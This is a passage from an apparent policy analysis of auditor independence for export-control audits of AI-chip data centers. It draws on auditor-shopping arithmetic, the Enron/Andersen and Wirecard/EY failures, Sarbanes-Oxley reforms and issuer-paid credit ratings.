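The inequality describes only auditors who care about nothing but money. Many auditors would report the violation even if it lost them money, but BIS cannot tell from a clean report which kind of auditor wrote it.

### Auditor shopping

An operator that can choose among auditors may get a clean report even if they are all honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 30% chance of passing a site that ought to fail, perhaps because they differ over how much proof of ownership is enough. The operator hires them in turn and stops at the first pass. The chance that all three would fail the site is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the operator has a 66% chance of getting a pass. With two auditors the chance is 51%, and with five it is 83%.

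These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that each auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. Three auditors who follow the same checklist and read the same customer file tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, a second and third attempt would leave the chance at 30%. Shopping for an auditor therefore helps the operator most where the standard is vague enough for auditors to disagree.

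Shopping also makes every pass less informative. Suppose one site in ten is bad and good sites always pass. If each operator hires one auditor and BIS sees the result, about 3% of the sites that pass are bad. If operators with bad sites can try three auditors and submit only the favorable report, about 7% of the sites that pass are bad. BIS could correct for this only if it knew how many auditors had examined each site.

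Cost is not a major obstacle to shopping for a lenient auditor. Three full audits of the Malaysian site would cost $1.2 million, or $240 for each of its 5,000 chips. The operator may not need to pay for all three, since asking each firm beforehand how it verifies ownership could be enough to identify the most lenient.

### Would reputation keep auditors honest?

The main reply to the payment argument is that an auditor has other clients to consider. DeAngelo developed this reply into an economic theory, which Simunic and Stein explain. Auditors learn about a client in the first year, so later audits cost less. Because several firms compete for a new client, the winner bids below its first-year cost and earns the money back through later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those later earnings, which gives the client power over the auditor.

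But an auditor who covers up a violation for one client risks losing the earnings from all other clients if the truth comes out. Those earnings work like a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits for cheating. Larger audit firms have more to forfeit, so DeAngelo concluded that they would be more independent.

The inequality shows how large the bond would have to be. If every client is worth the same V, the auditor reports the violation only if exposure would make it lose more than q ÷ p clients, whatever the size of the fee. On the illustrative figures, that is 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or ten clients. A global accounting firm could easily lose more than ten in a scandal. A specialist that audits eight data centers has fewer than ten to lose, so on these figures it does better on average by keeping quiet.

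Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditing has the learning curve on which the theory depends. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach "very vague". Having much to lose gives a firm a reason to report the breaches it finds, but doesn't necessarily make it better at finding them.

Some evidence supports DeAngelo. Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested whether auditors went easy on the clients that mattered most to a local office. No single client was important to any of the five largest US accounting firms as a whole, but the average client accounted for around 8% of a local office's business, measured by the clients' sales. Of the 2,439 companies studied, all with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a warning from their auditor that they might not survive the year. An office's larger clients were more likely to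 receive a warning than comparable smaller ones, the opposite of what would be expected if fees had bought leniency. The researchers concluded that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than losing the client.

Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in the study. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it shows how a researcher's independence can look doubtful even when the work has no fault.

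The result may not carry over to export control, where both p and L are probably smaller. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue. No comparable event exposes a data center's forbidden customer, and investors may lose nothing while that customer stays hidden.

Reputation also belongs mainly to the firm, but an individual signs the report. Moore and colleagues note that a partner's career can depend heavily on a few clients even if losing them would barely affect the firm. IESBA recognizes this problem in its code, where it tells firms to consider how much of a partner's or office's revenue comes from one client and suggests that a partner's pay should not depend significantly on that client's fees.

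### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The inequality and the reply based on reputation both assume that auditors know about a violation and choose whether to report it. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore have argued that this assumption is usually wrong. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC in 2000, Bazerman and Loewenstein wrote that people with a stake in a conclusion give too much weight to evidence for it and discount the rest, generally without realizing it. They concluded that neither stronger sanctions nor better training would help, because nobody can be deterred from doing something unintentionally, and that the only solution was to eliminate the conflict of interest.

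In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a major US accounting firm the same five short cases in which a company had used debatable accounting. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

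The difference of eight percentage points is modest but statistically significant. When the auditors had to put their own values on the disputed items, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. The setting was also artificial, with no real client and no fee. But the participants had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its collapse. The effect appeared anyway, so it could be larger when a real client is waiting for the report.

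Moore and colleagues also tested a possible way to reduce bias. They suspected that people approve someone else's biased figure more readily than they would produce one themselves, so they asked some auditors to work out the right accounting before judging the company's version. This made no significant difference. The result is a reason to doubt that data-center auditors would become much stricter simply by investigating a customer's ownership before reading the operator's file.

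In a second experiment, the researchers used paid volunteers instead of auditors. Some played advisers to the buyer or seller of a company and gave one valuation in public and another in private. They earned a bonus if their private valuation came close to a neutral expert panel's. Their private valuations still leaned toward the side they advised, which suggests that the advisers believed what they reported.

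Bias can also build over several years. Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor who lets a doubtful practice pass once may later defend it to avoid admitting the first mistake. In Malaysia, the auditor might accept the register entry in the first year because nothing looks wrong. In the second year, login records suggest that the customer's engineers work in China. Reporting this would mean explaining why the first report was clean, so the auditor has a new reason to believe the innocent explanation.

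If the three researchers are right, a larger L will deter an auditor who hides a violation but have less effect on one who sincerely fails to see it. Bazerman and Loewenstein probably went too far in dismissing sanctions altogether. An audit firm that fears a large penalty can assign a second reviewer who has never met the client, or require its staff to trace every customer to its ultimate owner, and these measures work on honest mistakes too. Moore and colleagues accept that firms have a reason to adopt such systems, but doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client.

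### Criteria for auditors of AI companies

The fullest recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose outside audits of the safety and security practices of companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Export compliance is a different subject, but the auditors would face a similar problem: a small number of wealthy clients with secrets to protect. Several of the authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could benefit if such audits became common. Their main criteria for independence are:

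- Auditors have no direct financial stake in the company, and the lead auditor in particular owns none of its shares.
- The fee does not depend on the result.
- No single client provides a material share of the audit firm's revenue.
- The firm keeps its audits strictly separate from consulting.
- Auditors disclose financial and advisory ties, and people wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.
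- Standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor.

Brundage and colleagues do not regard a company's internal audit department as independent enough. Excluding such departments would close one of the gaps in the Justice Department's clause. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but only at fixed points, and the auditor would record the company's objections.

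The paper considers a fixed fee necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favorable report. Dependence on access creates a similar problem. AI developers mostly admit outside assessors voluntarily, so an assessor who embarrasses a developer may not see its next model. The paper therefore calls for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that do not make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, insurers might pay, or a regulator might run a fund. The paper recommends no particular model, citing a lack of evidence on how well the alternatives work.

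They are also undecided about how much revenue from one client is too much. They call revenue "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and note that other fields usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. IESBA uses 15% for financial audits of listed companies and other public-interest organizations. A firm that exceeds this limit two years in a row must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion, and after five years it must normally give up the client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years.

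Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit than 10% or 15% because there are so few frontier companies to audit. That argument is weaker for data centers. Banks, hospitals and ordinary cloud companies buy security audits too, so a firm that checks AI chips can easily find other clients. The auditor would need total fees of about $2.7 million a year to keep the Malaysian operator's $400,000 below 15%, or $4 million to keep it below 10%.

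Even the stricter limit may be too loose. With the illustrative figures, the auditor reports a violation only if exposure would cost it more than $20 million. A firm with fees of $4 million a year takes in $20 million over five years, so even if exposure cost it all of that income, it would do no better by reporting than by staying silent. If a scandal would drive away only half its clients, the operator's share of its fees would have to be below 5% for the firm to do better by reporting.

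## Financial audit failures at Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a US energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, each chose and paid the firm that audited its accounts. Both collapsed after years of clean audit reports, Enron in 2001 and Wirecard in 2020, and critics of client-paid auditing often cite them. In DeAngelo's terms, Arthur Andersen failed to report a breach, since it knew a great deal about Enron's accounting and approved it anyway. EY instead failed to discover one. It apparently did not know that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash was missing, because it had accepted weak evidence that the money existed.

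### Enron's off-balance-sheet entities

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Much of its apparent strength came from special-purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity's debts and losses out of its own accounts if an outside investor controlled the entity and had put at least 3% of the entity's capital at risk. Enron could then sell assets to the entity and report the sale as a deal with an outsider.

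Some of these outsiders were Enron's own executives. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the board waived the company's code of conduct so that Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, could own and run partnerships that traded with Enron. The two active partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

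The most damaging deals involved four entities called the Raptors. Enron had already booked gains on some investments as profit, and it wanted protection in case those investments lost value. The Raptors promised to cover the losses, but their assets were largely Enron's own stock. Suppose a Raptor held $300 million of Enron stock and insured $500 million of investments. If the stock and the investments both fell by half, the Raptor would owe Enron $250 million and have only $150 million to pay it.

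LJM2, the outside investor, put $30 million into each Raptor. Enron had promised it $40 million back within six months, so LJM2 soon had little at risk and Enron was in effect insuring itself.

By early 2001 Enron's stock was falling and some of the Raptors had heavy losses. Enron accounted for the four together, so gains in some hid losses in others. Andersen's accounting experts considered this a "black-and-white" violation of the rules, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), but the Andersen team at Enron allowed it. Enron unwound the Raptors in late September 2001. On October 16 it announced a charge of about $1 billion against earnings, much of it from the Raptors. It also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion to correct an accounting method that Andersen had recommended.

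### What Andersen knew

Andersen had recorded its doubts about Enron for years. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, briefed the board's audit committee on the company's riskiest accounting. He wrote in a note for the meeting that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". The firm put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. Investors saw only the clean opinion that Andersen published each year.

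When Fastow proposed the first partnership, Benjamin Neuhausen of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting, wrote to Duncan that the idea was terrible and had "conflicts galore". Duncan agreed with Neuhausen but asked only that Enron's chief executive, top lawyer and board approve the partnership. The board approved it in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet.

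Another member of the group, Carl Bass, objected repeatedly from 1999 on to the Raptors and to Enron's plan to book a profit on a video venture with Blockbuster. Duncan's lawyer confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* that Enron executives had complained to Duncan about Bass. Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed* quotes an Andersen executive's note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." In March 2001, Andersen took Bass off Enron matters at Enron's request.

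A month earlier, 14 senior Andersen partners had met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling". They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). They decided to keep the client, reasoning that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

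Andersen said that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco, another off-the-books partnership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. An investigation commissioned by Enron's board blamed Andersen for failing in its professional duties. Andersen replied that the board was shifting blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Enron may well have deceived Andersen about Chewco, but Andersen cannot use that defense for the Raptors, because it had advised on them from start to finish.

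### What Enron paid

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting included $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, an arrangement Enron called "an integrated audit". Andersen's auditors therefore had to judge deals that their colleagues had helped to design, a clear example of the self-review threat.

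Robert Jaedicke, the former head of Enron's audit committee, told a Senate hearing that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that any who did "would not last very long."

Yet by the usual measure Andersen hardly depended on Enron. The firm earned roughly $9 billion a year worldwide, so Enron supplied about 0.6% of its revenue, far below the 15% at which IESBA's code now requires safeguards. If a firm's other clients really served as a bond for its honesty, Andersen's bond was enormous. The inequality from the previous section shows how enormous, with the same illustrative assumptions of five years of future fees and an even chance of losing the client by reporting:

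q × V = 0.5 × (5 × $100 million) = $250 million

L = 5 × $9 billion = $45 billion

$250 million ÷ $45 billion = 0.56%

On these figures, silence was profitable only if the chance of an exposure that destroyed the firm was below about one in 180. This suggests that the partners either badly underestimated that chance or did not think they were hiding anything. The firm's interest may also not have decided the matter, since Duncan's career depended on Enron far more than Andersen's revenue did. The partners' stated confidence in their own processes fits Bazerman and his colleagues' argument that auditors talk themselves into the client's view.

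### The shredding and the trial

Andersen collapsed because it destroyed documents. On October 10, 2001, Michael Odom, a partner who supervised Duncan, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the firm's policy on destroying unneeded documents. Odom said that if somebody sued the day after the documents were destroyed, "that's great". The policy prohibited destroying documents when a lawsuit was threatened, and by then an Andersen lawyer had noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".

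On October 19, Enron forwarded a letter from the SEC announcing its inquiry. Four days later, Duncan told the Enron team to comply with the policy, and staff destroyed large amounts of paper and electronic files. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

Federal prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The jury deadlocked after seven days, resumed at the judge's urging and convicted the firm three days later. Clients had been leaving for months, and SEC rules do not let a convicted felon audit listed companies. Andersen stopped auditing them at the end of August 2002, and almost all of its 85,000 employees worldwide left for other firms or lost their jobs.

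In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" that its conduct was lawful, but the justices held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing. That December, in *United States v. Andersen, LLP* (2005), the Fifth Circuit returned the case so that the government could move to dismiss it. The reversal came too late to save the firm, and it did not vindicate the audits, because the charge had concerned only the documents.

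### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, three weeks after the Senate subcommittee published its findings. Listed companies still pay their auditors under the act, but four of its changes were meant to make audits more reliable.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from keeping an audit client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other services. The firm may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. These rules would have ended the "integrated audit" at Enron and cut much of the $27 million in consulting fees. They would not have affected the $25 million audit fee, which alone gave the auditor enough reason to keep Enron happy.

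The act also moved the decision to hire the auditor from executives to the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management. The committee now sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work too, so a finance chief like Fastow cannot simply replace an auditor who objects. How much this helps depends on the directors. Jaedicke was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and the Enron committee's charter required it to ensure the auditor's independence. But the committee's members rarely spoke to Andersen outside formal meetings, and none had ever telephoned the firm.

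The third change created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Accounting firms had previously reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favorable review just as Enron was collapsing. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that gets most of its funding from fees on listed companies, and the SEC appoints its board members. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The PCAOB raises p, the chance of exposure in the inequality.

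Finally, the act requires the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

### Whether audits improved

The evidence is mostly indirect, because nobody knows how many violations auditors missed before 2002 or have missed since. Andersen's collapse frightened the other firms just as the law changed, so a simple comparison of the two periods would not show which of them caused any improvement.

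Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States fall under the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so the difference suggests that inspection can make audits stricter without changing who pays.

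The inspectors still often find that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. They found this in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These rates overstate the problem in auditing as a whole because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. An unsupported opinion may also turn out to be correct.

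A public inspector can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the lists came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspections, and the SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

Congress made the PCAOB independent of the firms it inspects, but the government that oversees it has since made its position less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chair. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB about 9% smaller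 than 2025's, and in January 2026 it named a new chair and three new members.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants. It told investors that, in countries where it had no license, it referred merchants to partner companies, which handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. Internal documents obtained by the Financial Times indicated that three such partners supplied just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

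The commissions supposedly stayed abroad. Wirecard had promised to cover any losses its partners suffered, such as those from customer refunds, and said a trustee held cash in escrow accounts as security. This gave the company an explanation for profits that never reached an account it controlled.

In October 2019, after the Financial Times questioned whether the partner business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board (the body that oversees a German company's executives) hired KPMG to investigate. EY remained the regular auditor. On June 18, 2020, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, according to BTW Media. Two Philippine banks supposed to hold the money said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents were forgeries. Wirecard filed for insolvency within a week, after admitting that the cash and half of its stated revenue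 did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

### The trustee's letters and KPMG's investigation

To check a client's cash, an auditor normally writes to the bank and has the bank reply directly, so the client can't alter the answer. At Wirecard, a trustee sent letters stating how much the bank accounts held. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY relied on these letters for the 2016 to 2018 financial statements without getting an answer from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. Because Wirecard had picked the trustee, the letters were not independent evidence of the balances.

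KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that the trustee's letters were the only evidence for about €1 billion of payments into the escrow accounts between 2016 and 2018. KPMG sought further evidence but received no bank statements or confirmations from the bank for those years. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered questions. KPMG could trace only €85 million, about 8% of the total, to accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

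Nobody could show KPMG that Wirecard had checked the trustee's reliability before giving it the money. A second trustee took over at the end of 2019, but the executives' formal resolution to appoint it is dated February 2020.

KPMG had more success when it compared Wirecard's documents with one another. It could check the calculations and contract terms, at least in part, for about 75% of the partners' revenue and could judge the plausibility of another 12%. It also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had found no material difference from the accounts. But Wirecard had supplied almost all of this material, mostly as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate, and a company that invents a business can make its contracts, invoices and transaction records agree.

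An inventory list that a data-center operator gives its auditor has the same weakness as the trustee's letters. If the auditor compares the list with the operator's purchase records and every serial number matches, this shows only that two of the operator's documents agree. The auditor gets better evidence by getting the serial numbers from the exporter and checking them against the chips in the racks.

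KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) presented this more favorably, asserting that the partner revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts" and listing the balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the evidence. KPMG did say that a forensic investigation sets a higher standard of evidence in some respects than an annual audit, but Wirecard was defending its accounts by arguing that ordinary auditors require less evidence.

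### The German regulator and EY

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, announced in April 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits of Wirecard, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. APAS fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, which include listed companies and banks. EY could keep its existing clients. APAS also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, as The Millennial Source's *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023) reports.

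The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, and the ban and the damage to its reputation probably cost it far more. Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, had already decided to replace EY as its auditor. Investors are still suing EY to recover their losses.

EY has attributed the missing money to a sophisticated global fraud, RTÉ reports, and there is good evidence of deception. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents in early 2020 that reached both KPMG and EY. But auditors check cash with the bank because a client might lie about it. The criminal trial of Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has lasted four years, and the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026). Braun denies wrongdoing and says he was a victim of the fraud, but the judges have found flaws in that argument, according to dpa-AFX's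 *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | Enron | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $52 million in 2000, with hopes of $100 million; Andersen removed a critic at the client's request | No public evidence that EY held back to protect its fee |
| Familiarity | Andersen helped design the deals and worked inside the company | EY had been the auditor for about a decade |
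| Weak evidence | Minor for the Raptors, which Andersen understood | Central: letters from a trustee instead of a bank |
| Deception by the client | Probable for Chewco | Central: forged documents and invented cash |
| Public supervisors | The SEC did not review Enron's annual reports for the last years before its collapse | German authorities went after Wirecard's critics |

Andersen's familiarity with Enron is hard to separate from the fees it earned there, because those fees paid for the close relationship. Journal of Accountancy notes that Andersen kept a whole floor of auditors at the company all year. Enron's directors saw this as an advantage because the auditors could advise on complicated deals from the beginning.

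Public supervisors failed worse in the German case, although none of the officials involved depended on Wirecard for their pay. A private panel and BaFin, the financial regulator, shared responsibility for checking companies' accounts. In 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on the company. The head of APAS, the audit regulator, later lost the post for trading Wirecard shares while it was looking into EY's audits.

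If a public body had assigned and paid both auditors, the outcome at Enron could have been different, because the company could not have had Bass replaced and Duncan would have had no $100 million account to protect. At Wirecard, an assigned auditor who accepted the trustee's letters would have missed the fraud just as EY did. Payment might still have mattered indirectly if EY did not press for bank confirmations to avoid annoying a valued client, but nobody has shown that this happened.

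Payment alone does not seem to explain Wirecard's audit failures. Wirecard also paid for KPMG's investigation, and KPMG still refused to say that the revenue was real. Unlike EY in its earlier audits, KPMG reported to the supervisory board rather than to the executives whose figures it was testing. It also had no earlier opinion on the same accounts to defend, and it knew from newspaper allegations where to look. EY eventually withheld its approval too, in June 2020, while it was still Wirecard's paid auditor.

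### Are these cases a biased sample?

Defenders of client-paid auditing can fairly object that Enron and Wirecard are weak evidence against it. Thousands of listed companies pay for an audit every year and very few collapse in a fraud, so studying only the scandals exaggerates the risk. Because almost all companies pay their auditors, this arrangement cannot by itself explain why these two failed.

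The objection is weaker where it claims that such failures are rare, because an audit failure, unlike a plane crash, can stay hidden until something exposes it. Wirecard's 2018 audit counted as a success until 2020. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and regulators were watching too. By comparing how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, the researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, and that about 10% of large US listed companies commit fraud in an average year.

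Their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. It also includes frauds that no auditor could reasonably have caught, so it does not measure how often auditors fail, let alone how often they fail because of who pays them. To measure the effect of who pays, researchers would need similar companies that do not pay their own auditors, and almost no listed companies fit that description. The closest substitute is to compare how an auditor treats its more and less valuable clients. Reynolds and Francis did this and found that auditors were tougher on the more valuable ones.

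## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit ratings provide a comparison that financial auditing lacks. In the early 1970s, the two leading US rating agencies graded many of the same bonds, but only one charged the issuers.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a grade from AAA for the safest debts down to D for those already in default. Investors rely on the rating much as BIS would rely on an audit. The issuer (the company or government that is borrowing) wants a high grade because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate.

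### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909. Three competitors had followed by 1924, and two of them merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, explains that the agencies originally sold manuals of their ratings to investors.

These early ratings had no legal force, but investors still responded to them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a railroad bond as riskier than its price implied, the bond's yield (the return that buyers demand) rose. This happened even though public information explained most of the grades.

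When agencies sold their ratings in manuals, an investor could learn a rating from a friend or a photocopy without paying for it. If the issuer pays, the agency can publish the rating freely and still cover its costs. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. This reason for charging the issuer doesn't apply to export-compliance audits, because BIS is the only reader and could buy the report itself if Congress gave it the money.

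### What happened when S&P switched

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A recession or a boom in the bond market should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations for the rise.

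The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. The rise lowered yields by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies an average bond issue of about $51 million. The effect is modest, like the eight-point difference in Moore and colleagues' experiment with auditors.

In the published version of 2012, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P or the issuer had more to gain. A new rating method adopted in 1974 would not obviously explain this pattern. The comparison is good evidence that the source of the fee can influence a professional opinion. It does not establish which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before the switch.

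### When a rating becomes a legal permission

From the 1930s on, US regulators wrote ratings into their rules. For example, banks could not hold bonds below a certain grade, and from 1975 brokerage firms could keep less capital in reserve against highly rated bonds. For these purposes, only ratings from agencies the SEC accepted as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" counted. The SEC explained in a 2007 release that laws used the term "to confer regulatory benefits or prescribe requirements".

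Partnoy (1999), a law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that these rules had changed what the agencies were selling. The agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s although their ratings had become less informative, and they often downgraded a borrower only after its troubles were public. Partnoy's explanation was that issuers were now paying mainly for a "regulatory license", meaning the legal advantages that come with a good rating, rather than for information.

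Partnoy illustrates the argument with an imaginary company that certifies meat. At first, shoppers pay attention to its grades only if the grades are accurate, so the company has to protect its reputation. Then the Department of Agriculture allows people to buy only Grade A meat and approves a few companies to award the grade. The certifier can now award Grade A to meat full of fat and filler without losing business, as long as the department doesn't withdraw its approval. It can also raise its prices, because sellers need the grade and have few other places to get it.

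An export-compliance audit that unlocks chip shipments would fit this description closely. Suppose continued access to chips is worth $10 million a year to the Malaysian operator, and a rigorous audit would also give it security advice worth $100,000. If the rigorous auditor has a 30% chance of failing the site and the lenient one always passes it, the two audits are worth:

Rigorous: 0.7 × $10 million + $0.1 million = $7.1 million

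Lenient: $10 million

Before fees, the operator gains $2.9 million a year by choosing the lenient auditor, about seven times what it now pays for its audit. These figures are illustrative and leave out the chance that BIS will later discover the violation. The operator also has more reason to want a rigorous audit if it worries that a customer is deceiving it. But a small amount of useful advice is unlikely to outweigh a large legal benefit.

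*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, agencies paid by issuers generally publish informative ratings, but if the regulatory benefit of a high rating is large enough, they stop gathering information and sell inflated ratings.

Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013) dispute Partnoy's history. They found that US courts were already using ratings before the 1930s to judge whether trustees had invested prudently. This suggests that regulators adopted a measure people already trusted, though Flandreau and Sławatyniec argue that the courts' reliance created a "legal license" with similar conflicts of interest. Partnoy's claim is also difficult to test on recent ratings. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, a rating may move a bond's price because it is informative or because the rules force some investors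 to respond to it.

Partnoy recommended replacing ratings in the rules with credit spreads. A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand on a risky bond, so it reflects the judgment of people with their own money at stake. BIS has no equivalent, because no market prices the chance that a data center is serving a forbidden customer. Lenders come closest, since they could lose money if BIS cut off the operator's chips, but they would probably look at the same audit report.

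BIS can still influence the auditor by threatening to withdraw its approval. In the meat example, once the grade has legal force, the certifier's standing with the department matters more than its reputation among shoppers. BIS has this power over the laboratories in the H200 rule but did not give itself the same power over the assessors in the rescinded security annex.

### Rating mortgage securities before 2008

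The legal value of a high rating mattered most for securities that investors could not easily assess. Banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold investors the right to the payments. They often pooled those securities again into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which is divided into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the AAA tranche at the top loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out. Because AAA notes pay investors the least interest, the bank arranging a CDO generally wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

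A relatively small number of investment banks arranged most of these deals, and each came back to the agencies many times, so a bank could threaten to take away much more than one fee. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites research by He, Qian and Strahan showing that larger issuers' mortgage securities got more favorable ratings and then performed worse. Investors had demanded higher yields on those issuers' deals, so they seem to have partly noticed the favorable treatment.

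The bank knew a lot about the likely rating before it formally asked for one. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the process:

1. The bank designed the CDO with the agency's own rating software, which it could use for free.
2. It sent an outline to one or more agencies for a preliminary evaluation while its sales staff were already presenting the deal to investors.
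3. The bank and the analysts discussed the assumptions behind the rating, and the bank could change the size of the tranches to get the grade it wanted.
4. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

The sale usually depended on the rating, because the offering documents set a minimum for each tranche. Before the 2010 reforms, investors might never learn that an agency had been unwilling to give the required rating.

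Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had refused only one deal while running a team that rated CDOs. The banker brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings. Gary Witt, who had held a similar post at Moody's, said banks threatened to drop an agency to win arguments over a rating.

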